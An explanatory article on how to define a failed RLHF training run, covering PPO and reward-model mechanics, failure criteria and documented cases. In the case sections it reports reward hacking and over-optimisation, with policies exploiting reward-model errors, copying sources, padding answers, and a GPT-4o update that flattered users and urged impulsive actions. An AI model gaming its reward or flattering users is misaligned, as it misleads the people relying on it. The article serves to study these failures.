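# What counts as a failed RLHF training run for a language model

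## What is an RLHF training run, and what must a definition of failure specify?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the second model. The method grew out of 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers soon applied it to text summaries, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on web text.

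Some practitioners report that RLHF works most of the time, others that runs often collapse. Both groups may be right, because they may be counting different things as failures. Following a single run from start to finish helps show what there is to count.

### From example responses to a reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) maps this process onto reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token, which Meta's LLaMA picks from a vocabulary of about 32,000. The policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over possible responses.

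Most other RLHF recipes are variations on the one in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the SFT model. One copy of the SFT model becomes the policy, which further training will change. Another copy stays frozen as the reference policy, so that the team can measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

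Next come the human comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The number gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) writes in this form:

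P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the response that the person preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50 per cent. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it scores two points higher, 88 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary (OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own examples averaged zero), and we cannot compare a reward of 3 in one project with a reward of 3 in another.

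The score is a fairly rough proxy for what people want. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices, and the models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the other contractors' choices.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

With a policy and a reward model in hand, the run proper can start. Its aim is to find the policy π that maximises

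E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

In this objective, x is a prompt from the training set, y is the current policy's response to it, E is the average over prompts and responses, and π_ref is the reference policy. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is zero when the two give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely have written. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its weight. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

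Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so the penalty for a drift of 20 nats is 0.4 points of reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a 0.4-point lead wins about 60 per cent of comparisons, so a fairly modest gain in predicted preference is enough to offset 20 nats of drift. According to *Back to Basics* (2024), setting β to zero, which removes the penalty, makes the model's text less coherent.

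The usual algorithm for the job is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the InstructGPT runs, one turn of the loop went like this:

1. The policy writes a response to each of 512 prompts, sampling at random from its own probabilities.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token, so that a token costs more the further its probability has risen above the reference policy's.
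4. A critic, which is another model, predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the response will bring. The difference between what came and what the critic predicted is the advantage of that token.
5. The code splits the batch into eight parts and updates the policy on each, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It also updates the critic, so that its next predictions are better.

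In Lambert's example of the fourth step, the critic predicts a value of 0.45 at an early token and the response turns out to be worth 0.73, so that token's advantage is 0.28. If the critic is badly wrong, the advantages are wrong too, and the policy moves in directions that have little to do with the reward. OpenAI started its critic from the reward model's weights and kept both at 6 billion parameters, even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

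PPO also limits the size of each update. It compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and once the ratio has moved more than a set amount from 1 in the intended direction, the token gets no further push. With OpenAI's limit of 0.2, a token whose probability is being raised from 10 per cent stops gaining at 12 per cent. This clipping limits change within one batch but doesn't prevent slow drift over hundreds of batches, which the KL penalty is meant to limit. InstructGPT's runs lasted 256,000 responses, or about 500 iterations of the loop, and each prompt appeared about eight times.

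### What the team sees while it runs

Some quantities take little extra work to record, because the loop already computes them or can get them from the same responses. These include the proxy reward, the KL divergence, the response length, the critic's prediction error (the critic loss) and the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. For example, *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) plots the average reward over a PPO run, with and without the KL penalty, alongside the average response length. Early in that run, responses grew longer as the reward rose, but the plots alone don't show whether the longer responses were better.

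Judging new responses takes hours of paid human work, and even OpenAI had most of its comparisons labelled by only one contractor each to limit the cost. Tests of other abilities, such as mathematics or factual knowledge, take computing time and have to be repeated for each saved state of the model (a checkpoint). *Investigating on RLHF methodology* ran such tests during training and stopped as soon as any score began to fall. Without them, a team may not know whether the model can still do arithmetic, even if its training curves look healthy.

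*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) gives a small example of the gap between reward and performance. Its runs are not RLHF in the strict sense: they use GRPO, a relative of PPO without a critic, and the paper judges them by the share of problems the model solves at the first attempt. Among the steps tabulated for the 3-billion-parameter model, step 60 has the highest average reward but the lowest share solved, at 84.4 per cent compared with 85.8 per cent at the best step. That difference is probably noise, but nobody could have inferred the share solved from the average reward.

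### Five things that a claim of failure has to fix

A report that an RLHF run failed means little unless it specifies a measure, a threshold, a comparison, a point in time and a unit.

Whether a training run counts as a failure can depend on the measure. OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred the responses of its first PPO models to those of GPT-3, but the same models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and translation from French. OpenAI then reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the updates. A definition based on human preference must also specify whose preferences count and what criteria they apply. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Chaudhari and colleagues note more generally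 that the people who judge the finished model may not be the people whose choices trained the reward model, so the policy can face one standard in training and another afterwards.

A threshold for failure has to exceed the noise in the measure. Lambert reports how much benchmark scores varied when the team behind Olmo 3, an openly documented model, tested the same reasoning models several times. The standard deviation was 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and 0.22 on MMLU, a test of knowledge. A one-point drop is therefore unremarkable on AlpacaEval but more than four standard deviations on MMLU. Lambert's rule of thumb for a broken training job is a drop of 10 to 20 points on tests whose scores normally hardly change. Careful people can disagree about whether to call a run failed when the drop is real but smaller than that.

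A definition of failure must also specify what the trained model is compared with. InstructGPT's largest model beat plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, but 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few well-chosen examples in its prompt. Comparing with the starting model tests whether training helped, comparing with the best checkpoint tests whether it went on too long, and comparing with a release standard tests whether the model is good enough to release. Even "the starting model" can be ambiguous. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the reference policy is the SFT model in the first round of training and the model from the first round in the second. A policy could therefore end the second round worse than its reference policy but still better than the SFT model.

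The point at which a run is judged matters because its metrics can both improve and worsen during training. In the PPO runs of *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which lasted 150 to 200 steps, the KL divergence usually fell during the second half. Under a limit on KL, the same run could therefore count as failed halfway through but not at the end. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a rival algorithm by reward and KL at the end of training, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms but misses problems that arose and resolved earlier. Other teams judge a run only after choosing among its checkpoints, so they don't count a late collapse.

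Finally, a definition must specify the unit, which determines the denominator of a failure rate. A failure can be a prompt the model answers badly, a bad checkpoint, a run that yields nothing usable, or a whole project that never produces a model. The counts differ enormously between these units. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as the last few runs, and says that Tülu 3, another open model, took on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations. He also advises running sweeps (sets of runs with different settings), then repeating the best settings with several seeds (the random numbers that start a run) and keeping the strongest result. A project of this kind can succeed despite many bad runs, and people who hear only about the released model can't tell how many there were.

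### Six candidate criteria

Most disputes about failed runs concern one of six criteria. Optimisation breakdown means training has stopped working as optimisation, through numerical errors or a sudden, lasting fall in reward or coherence. A large KL divergence means the policy has moved far from the reference policy, whatever the quality of its text. Reward hacking means the policy earns proxy reward by exploiting errors in the reward rather than by doing the task. It is one cause of over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lost diversity, called mode collapse when extreme, means the policy gives nearly the same few responses where many good ones exist. Lost capability, or the alignment tax, means the model has become worse at things it could do before. The sixth criterion is whether the run produced a usable policy, meaning a checkpoint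 that beats the starting model on held-out human judgement with an acceptable loss of other abilities.

### One run, several verdicts

A hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 200 steps, shows how these choices work together. After the run, the team pays people to compare each checkpoint's responses to new prompts with the SFT model's, without allowing ties.

| Step | Proxy reward | Comparisons won against the SFT model |
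|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 58% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 64% |
| 600 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 800 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 1,000 | −2.4 | 3% |

Quality peaks at step 400. At step 900 the text breaks down into repeated fragments, the reward drops, and neither recovers.

An engineer who counts any lasting breakdown as a failure will say this run failed, and so will a researcher who tests the last checkpoint. A colleague who saw only the reward curve up to step 800 would have called it a success, although the responses had been getting worse for 400 steps. The product team is pleased with the checkpoint from step 400, which has kept its other abilities and reached 64 per cent, well above the 55 per cent the team had asked for. But if the release standard is to beat the company's current model, and the step-400 checkpoint wins only 47 per cent of those comparisons, the run has failed.

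The number of failures also depends on the unit being judged. Under the 55 per cent threshold against the SFT model, two of the five trained checkpoints fail (steps 800 and 1,000), but the run passes because it contains a usable policy. Even at step 400, people preferred the SFT model's response on 36 per cent of prompts.

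## Which failed RLHF runs have been documented?

Published accounts of real runs are rarely as complete as the hypothetical one above, but six cases from 2019 to 2026 are documented well enough to compare. In two, the fault was in the code. In another two, it was in the reward model. In the remaining two, the people giving feedback rewarded something the developer didn't want. For at least two of the six, it is debatable whether anything failed.

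### Faults in the code

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a failed run from OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models. In one task, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens, and the reward model gave higher scores to positive, happy continuations. Contractors hired through Scale AI supplied the judgements by picking the best of four continuations. They had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful.

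Then someone reorganised part of the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The researchers don't spell out the algebra. Their account makes sense if the two flips cancelled for the penalty but not for the reward:

- The policy should maximise r − β · KL.
- With the whole expression reversed, it maximises −r + β · KL, and so earns reward for drifting away from ordinary English.
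- With the penalty's own sign reversed as well, it maximises −r − β · KL. It now looks for the worst-rated text but still pays for drifting.

Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which shows where such a run is heading. When the signs are right, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

so it favours responses that the reference policy would write anyway and that also score well. Put a minus sign in front of r, and it favours fluent responses that score badly. Given the contractors' instructions, that meant sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

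The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later wrote that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, could have prevented it by letting any contractor halt the run. This implies that contractors could see the output before the researchers did.

The run worked as an optimisation, since the loop maximised the quantity that the code gave it. A plot of that quantity would have looked healthy, while the reward model's raw score would have fallen steadily. The finished model was useless, but the project lost little more than one run. The sentiment model that OpenAI eventually trained beat the original GPT-2 in 88 per cent of comparisons.

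In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on three collections of text (children's stories, news and Wikipedia articles), with 250 PPO steps for each of the fifteen combinations. The preferred text in each pair was genuine, and the rejected text was cut off halfway, had its sentences shuffled or came from a different example. Because no people compared responses, the results concern PPO but not RLHF in the strict sense.

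The paper describes three ways such runs go wrong. One involves LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. In some versions of the widely used training software, the trainer marks those matrices as untrainable. The training loop still generates responses, scores them and computes a loss, but the policy never changes.

Another fault comes from rounding in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many teams use to save memory. It keeps only seven bits of each number's fraction. PPO computes its probability ratio from the difference between two log-probabilities, and when they are nearly equal, the rounding error can be larger than that difference. Haque and colleagues report ratios above a million within the first few steps in models of under 200 million parameters. A ratio that large requires the log-probabilities to differ by about 14, which is more than rounding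 a single token's value would normally produce, so the errors presumably compound.

In the remaining failure, a few extreme rewards push the policy towards text that the reference policy would almost never produce, and the output becomes incoherent. To fix this, the researchers rescale and clip the rewards, skip any small batch whose average ratio exceeds 5, and restore the previous weights whenever a parameter stops being a valid number.

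The paper calls all three failures reproducible, but its evidence is uneven. Only one experiment removes the fixes, and it uses only the 70-million-parameter model on children's stories. The version with frozen matrices gained exactly zero reward, as expected. A version with the matrices unfrozen by hand crashed in its first small batch, but it also lacked a reference model, so the crash can't be attributed to the number format alone. None of the versions reproduced the collapse into incoherent text.

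With the fixes in place, all fifteen runs finished, and Haque and colleagues describe them as stable, but few were useful. The proxy reward rose significantly in three runs, fell significantly in one and showed no clear change in the other eleven. In eight of the fifteen, it ended below the SFT model's reward, though mostly by a small amount. The 70-million-parameter model trained on children's stories ended 0.075 points below its SFT model after the repair. The broken run had ended level with the SFT model, so anyone comparing only final rewards would have chosen the run in which nothing trained. KL divergence would have distinguished the two runs, because it stays at exactly zero when the policy is frozen.

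### Faults in the reward model

The best-known anecdote about over-optimisation also concerns positive sentiment. An OpenAI team is said to have optimised a GPT model too strongly for a sentiment model's score, after which every story it continued turned into a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

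This probably happened because the sentiment model rated weddings as more positive than other happy events, which made a wedding the highest-scoring continuation of almost any story. The reward model scores each response separately, so repeating the same ending doesn't lower the policy's reward.

This account is a retelling in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post written at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post dates the run only to the time when the researcher Paul Christiano was at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that a colleague, Geoffrey Irving, started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models. Christiano later took over that team and left OpenAI at the start of 2021, so the run happened before then. The retelling doesn't give the model's size, the KL penalty or how many samples anyone looked at.

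Ziegler and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which they trained GPT-2 against a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews, but no evidence links the wedding model to it. When they removed the KL penalty, the output degenerated into strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". If the wedding stories were as coherent as reported, something was probably still limiting how far the model drifted from its original behavior.

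The story is specific and comes from someone in touch with the field, so it is reasonable to believe that such a run took place, but it can't support quantitative claims. The same post reprints better evidence of a similar fault, from the appendix of a later OpenAI paper on summarization. A policy in that paper, also over-optimized against its reward model, repeatedly wrote summaries from one template, including misspellings such as "postponees".

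In one set of runs from *A Long Way to Go*, PPO pushed the policy towards longer answers. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. The human feedback therefore came from the sites' users rather than hired labellers. Training raised the average answer length from 203 tokens to 257. The limit was 256, so nearly every answer must have reached it.

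An appendix describes a tendency towards "unboundedly long outputs". That is an extrapolation, because the length limit cut the answers short and nobody measured how long they would otherwise have become. The samples are unimpressive. In one, the trained model was asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on a Symbian phone and recommended Android functions. In another, its answer about the C programming language stopped in the middle of a code comment.

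The training succeeded, however, by the paper's main test. Twelve simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, preferred the trained policy's answers to the SFT model's in 58 per cent of comparisons. The researchers warn that these judges may themselves favour long answers, and a policy rewarded only for length did just as well, at 59 per cent. But length can't explain everything, because about half of the gain in proxy reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

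In their most informative experiment, the researchers balanced the preference data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones, then trained again. The average answer fell to 148 tokens, and the simulated judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary PPO policy 57 per cent of the time. The ordinary run had improved on its starting model, but it fell short of what the same method could achieve with better data. The researchers did not call that run a failure. They wrote of studying over-optimisation in "working" settings, and put their remark about unbounded length in the appendix.

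### Faults in what people rewarded

In the summarisation part of OpenAI's 2019 project, the code worked and the reward model seems to have learned the contractors' preferences fairly well, but those preferences were the wrong training target. The same GPT-2 model wrote summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Contractors chose the best of four summaries 60,000 times, and they kept judging new ones as the policy changed. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

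OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports the share of summary sentences that don't appear in the source, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged to contain only statements the source supports.

| Summaries from | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference summaries) | 96.7% | 98.9% | not judged | not judged |
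| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after RLHF | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The RLHF model almost never put anything in its own words when summarising news articles, but it was somewhat selective about what it copied. It began its summary with the article's first three words 78 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:".

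"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a summarization model, trained with RLHF, that mostly copied sentences from the source text. Contractors preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries for 84 per cent of news articles and 96 per cent of Reddit posts. The only summaries they liked better came from a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text. The researchers disagreed with the contractors about the reference summaries, which they found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. On ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference summaries, the RLHF model also scored below the supervised model on both datasets.

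The copying came partly from the instructions, which told contractors to mark down invented information but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and GPT-2 already copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so it received more reward for copying. But OpenAI thought this couldn't explain why contractors preferred copies to accurate summaries written by people. The contractors were probably saving time by following a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it".

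Agreement rates fit that suspicion. When shown four summaries of a Reddit post, two of the researchers chose the same one 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A researcher and a contractor agreed only 38 per cent of the time, according to the appendix of Ziegler and colleagues (their main text has 46 per cent). The researchers noticed the problem too late partly because of how they gathered the data. They needed judgements back within about half an hour to keep the training loop running, which left little time for checking, and they often discovered drops in quality only after a run had ended.

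This run was a failure only under some definitions. It produced a usable policy if the contractors are the right judges, since they preferred its summaries to the starting model's in more than 90 per cent of comparisons on both datasets. It was also much more truthful than the alternatives. The researchers judged this themselves on only thirty articles, but the gap of 26 to 8 on Reddit posts is too wide to attribute to chance. The copying model might suit someone who needs true sentences, but not someone who wants a summary.

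Six years later, OpenAI had a similar problem in a product with about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful" (Lambert, *Lecture 9*).

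By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it mainly blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial in isolation. One of them introduced short-term feedback by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

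That diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not describe a run without the thumbs signal. GPT-4o's reinforcement learning also combined several kinds of reward, covering correctness, safety and whether users liked the response, so the case counts as RLHF only in a broad sense.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. No evaluation before launch measured it either, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI launched the model because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

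Lambert concludes that the training run looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics. The post-mortem is consistent with this, but it includes no reward curves, and the tests it describes came after training. On his reading, the update was an undetected failure, meaning a fault in the trained behaviour that doesn't show up in any of the measures watched during training. The A/B test could not have helped much, because it measured whether users liked the responses, and the thumbs signal had already trained the model to be liked.

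### The six cases against the six criteria

The table applies the criteria from the previous section to each case. "Not reported" means the published accounts include no measurement that shows whether the case meets the criterion.

| Case | Optimisation breakdown | Large KL divergence | Reward hacking | Lost diversity | Lost capability | No usable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped signs, 2019 | No | Not reported | No, the reward itself was reversed | Yes, explicit text only | Not reported | Yes |
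| Small models before the fixes, 2026 | Yes, except in the frozen runs | Zero in the frozen runs, otherwise not reported | Possibly, in the collapsed runs | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Wedding parties, before 2021 | No | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Probably |
| Long Stack answers, 2023 | No | No limit set | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | No, on simulated judgement |
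| Copying summariser, 2019 | No | Not reported | Depends on whose judgement counts | Not reported | Arguably, it hardly paraphrased | No for the contractors, doubtful for the researchers |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No sign of it | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No sign of it offline | Yes, OpenAI withdrew it |

Only the small models suffered an optimisation breakdown, which is what many engineers mean by a failed run. In the other five cases the optimiser worked, but what it was optimising was flawed. People found the 2019 bug, the copying and the sycophancy by reading what the models wrote. No fault in any of the cases is reported to have been found from the KL divergence.

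The cases also differ in what failed. The flipped signs ruined one run. The copying affected a whole training recipe, since the reward came from the same contractors following the same instructions each time. In the GPT-4o case, a release failed, and OpenAI doesn't say whether an earlier checkpoint, or a version without the thumbs signal, would have been good enough to ship.

### What the record leaves out

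These six cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Most were published because they were strange, like the explicit text and the weddings, because the public had already seen them, like the GPT-4o update, or because they were useful to a paper about methods. The copying summariser is a partial exception, as OpenAI reported it among the project's main results.

Ordinary bad runs are documented in much less detail. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy for descriptive writing on 2,500 comparisons, and it performed poorly. They gave this a single sentence in a footnote, attributing it to randomness in reinforcement learning. They also left the error bars off one of their charts because they had not estimated the variance between training runs, which they believed was the largest source of variance. Repeating runs with fresh human labels would have cost too much.

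One table in *A Long Way to Go* compares four changes to PPO, such as penalising long answers, on three datasets. Four of the twelve entries are dashes because the reward failed to rise during training. Almost anyone would call those runs failures, but the paper gives few other details about them.

Companies have even less reason to describe their bad runs, and outsiders notice when one does. OpenAI published a detailed post on sycophancy only after a public rollback. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, had called its initial post "relatively thin", but he welcomed the later one and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

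Some failures informally attributed to RLHF came from other training methods. *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had "due to RLHF" in its title, and much of it is about the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Its author had spent months discussing these answers with dozens of people as an effect of RLHF, and nobody objected. Several credible sources then told the author that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train that model.

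## When has the optimisation itself broken down?

Of the six documented cases, only the small models had an optimisation breakdown, in which the updates stop improving even the score they are meant to improve. Most published measurements of breakdowns come from training on mathematics, code or search, where a program checks the answers. These runs use PPO or closely related algorithms, so they can break down in similar ways to RLHF runs, although they are not strictly RLHF.

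### The signs

The clearest sign is a loss or weight that becomes infinite or undefined, which invalidates every later calculation that uses it.

Engineers also watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the weight change computed from a batch. *R³L* (2026) reports a GRPO run on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, in which the norm jumped above 400 around step 190, just as the run began to collapse. In the baseline run in *RLoop* (2025), the norm climbed past 50 after about 600 stable steps, and the run collapsed around step 750. It makes more sense to compare a run's norm with its own normal level than to treat 50 or 400 as a general limit, since the norm stayed below 0.3 with RLoop's own method.

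Another sign is a sudden, lasting fall in reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent whose training reward dropped from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 steps. Its reward on held-out tasks also fell, from 0.230 to 0.014, so the drop was not just an error in measuring the training reward.

Entropy can fall too low or rise too high. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists a fall from 0.4 to below 0.05 as an early sign that a policy is starting to write identical responses. Entropy can also rise without limit until the policy picks tokens almost at random. The damage is also visible in the text, which repeats endlessly, runs into the length limit or shrinks to almost nothing.

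These signs rarely appear at the same time. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a model trained to answer questions with a search tool. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability it gave to correct responses slowly fell, while the reward kept rising and the gradient norm stayed steady. After step 120, that probability dropped sharply and the gradients exploded. The reward had begun to fall before the explosion, so a team that waited for the gradients to spike would have acted late.

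A very small gradient norm can also be a bad sign. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model in rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. In the fifth round, one oversized update at step 20 moved the policy far from the reference policy. The gradient norm then fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, and the policy loss was exactly zero for the next fifty steps. Meanwhile, the KL term shrank from 0.74 to 0.055 because the penalty kept pulling the policy back towards the reference policy. The end of the logs therefore showed a small KL and no spikes, even though the model was learning nothing.

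### How a PPO update does the damage

PPO's clipping has a gap. If ρ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the batch, the code maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the token's advantage, ε is the limit (0.2 in OpenAI's runs), and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest end of that range.

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 and its ratio has reached 30. The objective takes the smaller of the unclipped term, 30, and the clipped term, 1.2. The clipped term doesn't depend on the policy, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −30 and −1.2. The objective takes −30, and the token's gradient is thirty times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) attribute gradient explosions in which bad samples dominate the update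 to this one-sided limit.

A token's ratio can reach 30 even when its advantage is negative and training should be making it rarer. The code updates the policy several times on each batch, and all tokens share the same weights, so making one token more likely can accidentally make another more likely. A token that starts at a probability of 0.1 per cent only has to rise to 3 per cent to reach a ratio of 30. More updates per batch make this more likely. In the GRPO experiments of *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), training became unstable at around eight passes over each batch. Four passes were safe on their own, but training could still collapse when the batch was also large relative to each update.

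A critic that misjudges responses makes this worse. If the critic in Lambert's example had predicted 1.5 for the response worth 0.73, the advantage would have been −0.77 instead of +0.28, and PPO would have made a decent response less likely. Lowering the probability of that response's tokens raises the probability of others, including some that make no sense in context.

After a bad update in RLHF, the damaged policy generates the next batch of training data, so the data get worse along with the model. In supervised training, a bad update leaves the data unchanged. The reward model then has to score text unlike anything in the human comparisons it was trained on, and the critic has to estimate the value of text it has not been trained on.

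GRPO has no critic, but it can run out of useful data in its own way. It compares each response with the others written for the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If every response in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The coding agent in *LEGO-RL* ended up in this state. At two of its last three steps, no group contained both right and wrong solutions. The KL term had grown to 150 times its initial size, so the penalty dominated what was left of the updates.

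Liu and colleagues tested ten algorithms on one vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, using questions with checkable answers and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. GRPO, GRPO without clipping, RLOO and REINFORCE++ all collapsed partway through training. Of the six that didn't, one was GRPO with an extra limit that caps the probability ratio at 3 when the advantage is negative, and another was GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. The other four don't multiply the advantage by the ratio.

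This is fairly good evidence that large ratios cause collapses, although all ten algorithms shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Two of the six "stable" algorithms learned to write almost nothing except the marker that opens a reasoning passage, because correct formatting earned reward. So four of the ten runs failed if only unstable training counts as failure, or six if degenerate text counts too.

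### Pattern collapse

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance studied instability in RLHF with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They ran most of their experiments on a Chinese model of 7 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on a million instructions. Hired annotators labelled 39,000 pairs of responses for the reward model. PPO training used 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness, and the policy generated 128 responses per batch.

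The researchers wanted to know which logged quantities reveal trouble, so they plotted them alongside the policy's win rate against the SFT model. With plain PPO, the training loss settled down and the reward kept rising, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses better, and the win rate fell. As reward and win rate parted, three other measures moved:

- KL divergence from the reference policy grew.
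- Responses became longer.
- Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the policy finds its own text, went down.

The distribution of rewards also changed. It had kept its shape while training was stable, then grew a long tail.

Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse. The policy learned ways of writing that earned undeserved high scores from the reward model, and it used them everywhere. The reward model was easy to exploit. In its worst errors on Chinese test pairs, it gave higher scores to longer answers that contained invented facts.

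Some fixes worked much better than others. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made no real difference. Normalising and clipping the rewards steadied training for a while, but the other curves were still rising slowly, which suggested that pattern collapse would come later. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 gave lasting stability. Anthropic had earlier seen little effect from a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of 0.001. Training the critic before letting the policy change also helped. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable, could keep training stable, but it needed a cap, and changing that cap by 10 per cent made the runs fail.

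The team combined the most effective fixes into a version called PPO-max, which ran steadily for 10,000 steps. Annotators preferred the English PPO-max model to its SFT model by 62 per cent to 5 per cent on harmlessness and by 44 per cent to 30 per cent on helpfulness. These comparisons show that the combined fixes worked, but not which ones were responsible, because the researchers compared individual fixes mainly by how steady the training curves looked. They acknowledge that stability doesn't guarantee better results.

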